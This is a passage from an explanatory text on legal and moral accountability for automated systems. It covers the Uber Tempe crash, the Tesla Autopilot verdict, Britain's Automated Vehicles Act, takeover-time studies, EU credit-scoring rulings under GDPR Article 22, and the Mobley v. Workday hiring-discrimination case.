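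The level describes what the designers intend the car to do, which may not match the job of the person in the driver's seat. Someone still needs to watch a car being tested for level 4 as closely as a level 2 car, because its developers expect it to make mistakes. This mismatch causes confusion about the level of the car in the best-known crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) regards it as a level 4 design under development, while *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, puts it at level 3.

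### How the car in Tempe lost track of a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person on board, sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the car's records.

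The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the usual goal of objects in its class. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
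|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crosses the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

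Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but the system never kept one classification of her long enough to detect this from her movement. It also never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have predicted that she would cross outside a crosswalk unless it had already tracked her doing so.

Uber knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks, because its training course prepared operators for them. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. The software, however, didn't anticipate them. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the software reclassified it. In Uber's simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the collision.

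### A second of deliberate inaction

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could still have slowed the car. But Uber's engineers had programmed it to take no action for one second, while it checked for a false alarm, if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration of gravity. It didn't alert the operator during that second. Afterwards, if the permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the system would apply it. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, without braking hard to make the impact less severe.

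The alert therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, when it was about 12 feet away. Vasquez touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

Uber's engineers interpreted the predictions in advance when they chose the one-second delay, as did whoever set the threshold in the bridge example. They judged the system's emergency predictions too unreliable to act on immediately, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. This was reasonable for an unfinished system, but it left a human to handle the emergency without a warning from the car.

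Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, whenever its own system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, also found that the standard car would avoid the pedestrian or slow down considerably. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had solved the radar problem and left Volvo's system on.

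### What the operator was doing

A camera facing the driver's seat recorded Vasquez throughout. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone. In roughly the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Her final glance began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. Records from a streaming service show that her account was playing a television programme for the whole trip.

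The NTSB then worked out what an attentive driver could have done. The car came out of a long curve 3.9 seconds before impact. Herzberg was entering the next lane under street lights, and nothing blocked the view. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve would have stopped in time. The investigators estimated that a driver would have had two to four seconds to see her and react, depending on when the driver first noticed her.

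Vasquez's lawyers gave a different account, saying that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee while the television programme played on her personal phone on the passenger seat (Newsday, 2023). She had earlier told NTSB investigators that the work phone was on the passenger seat and her own was in her purse. She also told them that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no such use.

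### What the NTSB said about Uber

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It found that three failings by Uber contributed: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a machine poorly because it seldom fails. The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture.

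Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had taken on safety management without experience in it. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one to run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet.

Uber already had cameras in its cars that could show operators looking away, but it seldom looked at the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking Uber's rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

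The NTSB also criticised Arizona for letting companies test such cars without first examining their safety plans, and the federal road safety agency for making safety reports voluntary. Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of drugs, also contributed to the crash.

None of this was a legal judgment. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The agency could ask Uber to explain itself and recommend changes, but couldn't punish anyone.

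### One prosecution

The local prosecutor, in Maricopa County, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because his office had previously worked with Uber. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, returned it with a one-page letter. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons. She recommended that an expert analyse the crash video to establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, as Fortune (2019) reported, so no civil jury decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

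Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The conviction was for an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

At sentencing, the prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time. The court could consider this when choosing the sentence, but it couldn't assign part of the guilt to Uber, which had not been charged. Because of the plea, no jury heard evidence about which phone she was looking at.

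### Was she a moral crumple zone?

Madeleine Clare Elish has applied her idea of the moral crumple zone to the operator in Tempe, and the evidence on how blame was distributed supports her. Several people at Uber made decisions that contributed to Herzberg's death, including removing the second operator and programming the one-second delay, but only Vasquez was convicted. Vasquez's presence also made those decisions easier to defend, because Uber could say the operator would make up for each missing safeguard.

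Elish's term also implies that Vasquez had little control over the system, which is harder to accept. She had a working brake pedal, a clear view and probably enough time to react. Unlike the overseers in the last flight of the drone experiment, she could probably have prevented the crash by looking up.

Elish's defenders can reply that two seconds is the wrong period to examine. Vasquez was supposed to spend a whole shift alone watching a car that usually drove well, far longer than Bainbridge's half-hour limit for this kind of watching. A company that gives people such a job can expect some of them to stop paying attention. The commentator behind the website Visual Expert similarly objects that the NTSB's finding against Vasquez contradicts the NTSB's own analysis of how badly people supervise self-driving cars.

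That argument explains a wandering mind better than what the camera recorded. Vasquez took out her phone in the garage before the drive began, and it was streaming before she reached a public road, so her attention didn't just fade during a long, dull watch. Months of uneventful driving may have persuaded her that she didn't need to watch, which the NTSB calls complacency, but she still chose to break a rule whose purpose was obvious.

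She was therefore to blame, but she also took blame that belonged to others. An operator who was looking straight ahead but missed Herzberg out of boredom would fit Elish's definition much better. So would Vasquez, if she was reading messages that her job required her to read. For Uber, it is more useful to ask whether the company would have run the cars differently had it known that it would share the blame.

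### How a Florida jury divided the fault

A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault, which the Arizona criminal court couldn't do. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he was supposed to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

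Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had sold Autopilot in a way that encouraged drivers to trust it too much, and had let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for. McGee accepted that he should have been watching, but said he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

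In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the damages against Tesla as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

The first two sums are Tesla's 33% share of a total loss of about $129 million. The jury assigned about twice as large a share to McGee, the driver, although he had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial. It still found Tesla's conduct bad enough to punish separately, and the punitive damages, which applied only to Tesla, raised what the company owed from about $43 million to $243 million.

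Within a month, Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026. According to Insurance Journal (2026), she wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was still pending in August 2026.

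Several outside groups have asked that court to help Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. WLF (2026), a legal group that often supports businesses, argues that Tesla's conduct wasn't reprehensible enough for punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tripling Tesla's own share would give about $128 million, while tripling the total loss would give more than the jury awarded. The division of fault could therefore affect punitive damages as well as compensatory damages.

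The Chamber's objection raises the main difficulty with holding makers liable at level 2. Every driver could prevent crashes like this one by following the instructions, and a maker can't force them to. But a maker has records from many cars and can learn how drivers behave. If it knows that a predictable share of them will look away, it can monitor their eyes, restrict the system to suitable roads or make more modest claims about it. This argument resembles the case for holding the road authority responsible for its threshold.

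One verdict doesn't show how other juries will decide. Two California juries sided with Tesla in Autopilot cases in 2023. Drivers also still face prosecution. In 2022, California prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after his car ran a red light while on Autopilot and killed two people. Newsday describes the case as probably the first felony case of its kind.

Vasquez and McGee made much the same mistake, but the legal outcomes for Uber and Tesla were very different. Uber had more control over its operator than Tesla had over its customer, because it employed Vasquez, set her hours and had a camera pointed at her. Yet no court found Uber at fault, because prosecutors decided not to charge it and the family settled, while Tesla faced a jury.

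### Great Britain's rules for self-driving cars

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to settle in advance who is accountable for an automated car in Great Britain. Its main distinction is almost the same as the one between SAE levels 2 and 3, though it doesn't use SAE's numbers. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching it in order to intervene. The Act requires a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

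Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can investigate the company, fine it, require changes or suspend the car's authorisation. The company and its senior managers can be prosecuted for hiding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information.

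The person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car is driving itself. This person can't be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. Other duties remain, including having insurance and making sure child passengers wear seat belts. The user-in-charge also has to stay fit to drive, so sleeping or drinking heavily is still against the rules.

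The car can end this arrangement with a *transition demand*, a signal to take control within a set period. The user-in-charge keeps the immunity until that period ends, then loses it whether or not he or she has taken control. The car must still be able to deal safely with a person who doesn't respond, for example by stopping. Some cars will have no user-in-charge, and a licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing them.

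A separate, earlier law from 2018 covers compensation. If an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective or wait while the insurer and the manufacturer argue about it.

The Act would not have given Vasquez or McGee immunity. Both would still have counted as drivers, because each car needed a human to watch it and so could not have qualified as self-driving. For a car like McGee's, the more relevant part is the ban on marketing that could mislead people into thinking an unauthorised car can drive itself. The Act clearly protects people whose cars no longer need watching, but supervising drivers, whose job is the hardest to do well, remain under the old rules.

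The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it isn't yet in effect because it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025, the government said it would allow small trials of taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026, and aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private motorists can't yet rely on the immunity.

### How long a person needs to take over

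The Act requires a transition period long enough for the person to prepare and take control, but doesn't specify a number of seconds. Estimates from experiments vary widely, partly because the experiments measure different things.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 people in a motorway simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for people who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. The slowest took more than 25 seconds. The drivers could take as long as they liked, so the long times don't show that they couldn't have reacted faster. But a takeover period set at the median would be too short for half of them.

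Drivers respond faster when they have less time, but not necessarily well. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided and acted sooner, but their manoeuvres were generally worse. A quick response to a short deadline can therefore look like a successful takeover and still end in a crash.

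Drivers take hold of the wheel well before they can drive normally again. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after a simulated automated car handed back control. If a crash happens 15 seconds after the handover, the law may treat the person as an ordinary driver even though the automation has left them driving worse than usual.

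Bo Zhang and colleagues' review of 129 studies, *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), found that people took longer to take over when they had been holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. They took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had practised before, and when the car alerted them with sound or vibration. One weakness of simulator results is that participants know they are in an experiment and probably expect something to happen.

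Under an international regulation for level 3 lane-keeping systems, a car must wait at least ten seconds after a transition demand before starting its emergency stopping procedure, except in urgent cases. Ten seconds is longer than most of the times above, but to give that much warning, the car has to detect the problem early. At 70 mph, a car travels about 313 metres in ten seconds. The longest-range radar on Uber's test car had a range of 180 metres, which a car covers in less than six seconds at that speed.

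The transition demand works for limits that the car can predict. A car can give ten seconds' notice of its motorway exit because the exit is on its map. When a person steps into the road, there is no time for that much notice, so the car has to handle the hazard itself. The worst failures are the unpredicted ones. In Tempe, the system still hadn't recognised an emergency 1.5 seconds before impact, so no rule about notice would have helped.

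This makes the moment of handover important for accountability. A maker that could pass control back just before a crash would have an incentive to do so, because the human would then be the driver. The British Act limits this by keeping the user-in-charge immune until the transition period ends. The strength of that protection will depend on how long a transition period the regulator accepts, and on whether the car reliably records when it demanded the handover and what the person could have seen at the time.

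## Credit scores and job screening: when the maker of the score must answer

Tesla argued that the driver was at fault, and companies that sell predictions can make a similar argument about their customers. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, told a woman whom a lender had turned down that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Workday, a California company whose software handles job applications, argues that employers decide whom to hire. Courts in the European Union and California have refused to accept this as a complete defence, for different reasons.

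### What the lender adds to a credit score

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how SCHUFA produces a score. SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as people in that group have behaved. The score is the resulting probability that she will, for example, repay a loan.

The lender still has to choose a cut-off. Suppose a bank earns €600 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses €6,000 if the borrower defaults. With a default probability *p*, lending pays when (1 − *p*) × €600 exceeds *p* × €6,000, or when *p* is below 9.1%. A bank that earns €1,200 on the same loan breaks even at 16.7%, so it would accept an applicant with a 12% risk whom the first bank would refuse. SCHUFA's defence is right to the extent that the lender chose the cut-off and should answer for it.

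But neither bank can easily check the 12%, because neither knows how the agency weighed the applicant's data. If the agency gave too much weight to one old debt and her true risk is 5%, then even with a sensible cut-off, the first bank refuses her by mistake and can't find the error.

### Article 22 and the refused loan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest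 the decision. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The woman in the SCHUFA case, whom the court papers call OQ, asked the agency to disclose the data it held about her and erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

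On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice answered that it could. It went through the article's three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The Court read this word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will meet her payments.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation did.
- The effect must be significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer asks a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases.

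Calculating the score therefore counts as an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so an agency can breach it even if the person affected never complains.

Under a narrower reading, SCHUFA would have had no duty to give the information needed to explain a refusal, because it would not have counted as having decided anything. The bank might have had a duty to explain, but it generally didn't have that information. If a bank employee had approved each refusal, the bank could also have disputed its duty by arguing that its own decision wasn't solely automated. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the Article 22 obligation now falls on the credit agency rather than just on the lender.

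Besides requiring an explanation, the ruling bars the agency from producing such scores for that use unless one of the exceptions applies. SCHUFA's best chance of an exception was a German law on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the law was enough, because it regulates the use of scores and not their calculation. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden for a decision on whether German law provides a valid exception.

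### When does a lender "draw strongly" on a score?

The test makes SCHUFA's legal position depend on what its customers do. The same 12% may count as a decision if the bank receiving it refuses nearly everyone above its cut-off, but only as information if the bank treats it as one consideration among many. An agency could ask its customers to promise not to rely strongly on its scores, but they could sign without changing how they use them.

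A high refusal rate suggests strong reliance on the score but doesn't prove it, because a bank that examined every file independently might refuse the same people. A regulator could learn more by comparing applicants on either side of the cut-off. Suppose the bank refuses 97% of applicants whose risk score is just above the 9.1% cut-off and 20% of those just below it. The two groups' finances are almost the same, so their scores explain most of the difference. If the bank judged each file independently, the refusal rate would change little at the cut-off.

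In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The proposal would make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. That would help banks that lend online more than it would help a credit agency, which has no contract with the applicant. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree before the proposal becomes law.

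### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what the scorer has to explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed showed very good credit standing, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information, but the company gave her none. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided the company had done enough, so she went to court again.

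An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman who had been scored should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

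The Court of Justice instead held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency "actually applied", in a form she can understand. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard. It may be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. She could then point out that she had lived there longer than its records showed, or object that moving house is weak evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month.

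This kind of explanation is more useful to most people than a formula, but it is harder to verify. CK had good reason to be suspicious, since the disclosed score contradicted the refusal. The Court addressed part of this problem by ruling that an agency claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule against access that would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. The public still doesn't know the weights in VioGén, and the patients suing UnitedHealth couldn't obtain the source code of nH Predict. The Court's ruling at least allows someone independent of the agency to examine the equivalent material.

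### Derek Mobley's hundred applications

Article 22 doesn't apply in the United States, where Derek Mobley is suing Workday under laws against employment discrimination. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with employers that use Workday's screening tools, and none of them hired him. He says one job's requirements mirrored work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. He says he applied for another at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

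Mobley's main claim is *disparate impact*, which means that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. For this claim, he doesn't have to show that anyone meant to discriminate. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let it continue but dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects isn't the same as intending them.

The judge found the allegations plausible partly because of the number and timing of the rejections. She compared them to a hundred qualified applicants like Mobley all failing with one employer. This comparison favors Mobley. If one in 20 such applications normally passed the first screening, 100 straight failures would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time, but if one in 50 passed, they would happen 13% of the time. His applications also shared the same work history, so a weakness unrelated to age or race could have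 hurt all of them. The pattern of rejections is enough to justify collecting evidence, which is all the judge had to decide, but a trial would need figures for many applicants.

### Can software be an employer's agent?

US employment law applies to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that it was neither, because it only supplied software. Lin disagreed, reasoning that a company can be an employer's agent if the employer hands it a traditional part of hiring, such as rejecting candidates or choosing who advances, whether the company uses people or software to do it.

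She tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical case in which a supplier sells employers a tool that, without their knowledge, screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers can't be liable for intentional discrimination because they don't know about the screening, so if the law doesn't cover the supplier, nobody is liable. The Court of Justice found the same kind of gap in credit scoring, where the party with the relevant knowledge didn't have the legal duty.

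Lin also limited the theory. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards those over forty, the maker of the spreadsheet program isn't an agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. According to the complaint, Workday's tools do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

The midnight timing of the rejection email therefore doesn't show whose criterion Mobley failed. Software clearly could have sent the email, but the employer might have written the rule it applied, for example by requiring a certificate that Mobley lacked. Workday would then resemble the maker of the spreadsheet.

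Lin rejected a second theory, that Workday is an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't alleged that it finds workers for employers. She didn't need to rule on a third theory, that Workday is an indirect employer.

### Workday's position and the 2025 certification

In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to notify other people over forty who might want to join his age claim. *Mobley v. Workday* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) records Workday's objections. Workday said that it doesn't "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict" how likely applicants are to succeed in a job, and that its customers can turn the AI features on or off, or ignore them. It also argued that employers differ too much for their applicants to have a common complaint.

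One of the features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advertisement with those in an application. It reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or as pending or impossible to score. Lin thought a "low" rating could amount to refusing to recommend an applicant, even if the software can't reject anyone without the employer's participation. She left the parties to work out whether "fair" and "good" ratings count too.

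The group includes people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. The result must not have been a recommendation to hire, and either the employer must have received it or the software must have rejected the applicant automatically. The group excludes people whom the software sorted only by criteria the employer had chosen. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that notices might therefore go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that this was no reason to leave them uninformed.

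The standard at this stage is low. The order's only direct effect is to let eligible people learn of the case and opt in. After the two sides exchange evidence, Workday can ask the court to break up the group and make each applicant sue alone.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate-impact claims. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026. HR Dive reports that she dismissed some claims under California law and one woman's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs correct them.

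The plaintiffs corrected their claims, and on 22 June 2026 the judge let them proceed. They now alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. That was enough of a connection for California's employment law to apply, even to applicants who live elsewhere. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the ruling from the perspective of lawyers who defend employers.

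More important for the defence that customers decide, Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability as an agent had to depend on its customers' liability. She held that under California law Workday answers directly for its own part in hiring. In 2024, she had dismissed a different California claim, that Workday helped employers to discriminate, partly because Mobley hadn't identified any employer that did so. Claims against Workday for its own conduct don't require him to identify one.

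Jill Hughes brought the disability claim that Lin restored. She alleges discrimination because of her asthma and history of cancer, and argues that screening tools can infer poor health from signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory that Workday is liable for how it hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had added them without the court's permission.

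In early July, the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. All of these rulings are procedural. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they make hiring decisions.

### When people screen applicants alongside a biased AI

Workday's argument assumes that employers' staff form their own view of each applicant. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far people do this when AI recommendations are biased. They asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 jobs, including systems analyst, nurse practitioner and housekeeper. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, and the researchers simulated AI recommendations with different amounts of racial bias.

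University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI or its recommendations were neutral. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* notes that they did so even when the bias was moderate. HR Dive quotes Kyra Wilson, who led the study, saying that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless those biases were obvious.

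The effect was somewhat weaker when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link a group, such as a race, with a quality, such as high status. The researchers found that taking the test could make people 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job. This gain is modest compared with the influence of the recommendations, perhaps because the test draws attention to people's own prejudices, while here the bias came from the machine.

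Human review would therefore remove little of a tool's bias. Suppose the tool ranks the white candidate higher in 80% of equally matched pairs, and reviewers follow its ranking 90% of the time, whichever candidate is ranked higher. They would choose the white candidate in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of pairs. Without the tool, they would have done so in 50%.

The experiment probably shows people at their most compliant. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had little reason to disagree with any single recommendation. A recruiter comparing a strong candidate with a weak one might disagree more often. The choices also didn't affect anyone's job, and participants didn't have to justify them to an employer. The result doesn't show that any commercial product is biased. In another study, University of Washington researchers found that three large language models (systems like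 ChatGPT) favoured white-associated names 85% of the time when ranking résumés, but Workday describes Candidate Skills Match as a comparison of skills.

### How much can the provider control?

A provider can reasonably object that it can't control what its customers do with a score. Workday doesn't know how carefully a recruiter reads the applications marked "low", and SCHUFA doesn't set a bank's profit margin. If providers had to answer for every use, they might stop selling useful predictions or demand to supervise their customers' decisions. The objection is strongest when a customer violates the provider's instructions, for example by using a score for a purpose the provider has ruled out.

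The usual reply is that the provider knows the error rates and designs the display. The second point is convincing. A recruiter who sees "low" is reading an interpretation somebody at Workday prepared, much like the bridge engineer who sees a red mark. A different display could list the skills the software didn't find, and the recruiter might then notice that the applicant described one of them in other words. The provider chooses the display once for all its customers, before any of them uses the tool.

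The first half is only partly true. A credit agency can learn whether people who received loans repaid them, but not whether the people refused would have done so. If every bank refuses applicants with a 12% risk, nobody can check whether 12% was right. Workday's contracts normally prohibit it from viewing applicants' confidential data, so it may not know how its ratings differ by age. However, it could write contracts that let it test for such differences, or run tests on invented résumés, as Wilson and colleagues did. *BiasLab* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in language models, recommends that employers evaluate these tools before using them.

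The provider may not know the error rates, but it is usually in the best position to measure them, and it can spread the cost over thousands of customers. It should answer for how accurate the prediction is, including for different groups of people, and for how it presents the result. The customer should answer for the cut-off, for choosing to use the tool on these applicants, and for whether its staff have time to disagree with the prediction. An applicant often can't tell which of the two failed, so a rule that required her to name the right one before getting any information would defeat most claims.

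The Court of Justice looks at how heavily the lender relies on the score, and its ruling gives a loan applicant a right to an explanation before she has proved any harm. The court in California looks at whether the employer handed over part of its hiring. If it did, a job applicant can win compensation, but she has to sue and prove a disparity across many people.

### Who has the evidence?

To reconstruct why someone lost a loan or a job, an investigator needs records from both companies.

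| Evidence | Credit scoring | Job screening through Workday |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's data | The agency has its own file and the lender has the loan application | Workday stores it for the employer |
| How the tool produced the score | The agency | Workday |
| Whether the customer used the score | The lender | The employer, though Workday can see which AI features are switched on |
| Why the customer refused | The lender | The employer |
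| Results for similar applicants | Each lender for its own, the agency for scores across lenders | Each employer for its own, Workday's systems across employers |

A rejected applicant may have only a rejection email. In Europe, she can ask for her data and an explanation without suing, but in the United States she generally needs a lawsuit to get them. Workday acknowledged that it can retrieve an applicant's rating if the employer consents, and its contracts let it access applicant data under a court order. Even with that data, someone may have to infer the applicant's age from a graduation year.

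The last row is the most important for a claim of discrimination. One employer may have rejected too few older applicants to show a pattern, but records from hundreds of employers could reveal one. Those records could also clear Workday if older applicants received "low" no more often than younger ones with the same skills.

These records also have to last until someone examines them. OQ complained to the commissioner in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. By then, SCHUFA said it had already erased the disputed score.

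## Legal duties to keep a human involved, and their critics

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone, so a company can try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign off on the software's predictions. Courts and legislators have responded by trying to require that employee to use their own judgement. They can order a judge to explain a sentence or a company to appoint a reviewer, but they can't tell whether that person interpreted the prediction or just repeated it.

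### A risk score at sentencing in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The report the judge read before sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending on three scales from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge told him that COMPAS identified him as a high risk to the community, then ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

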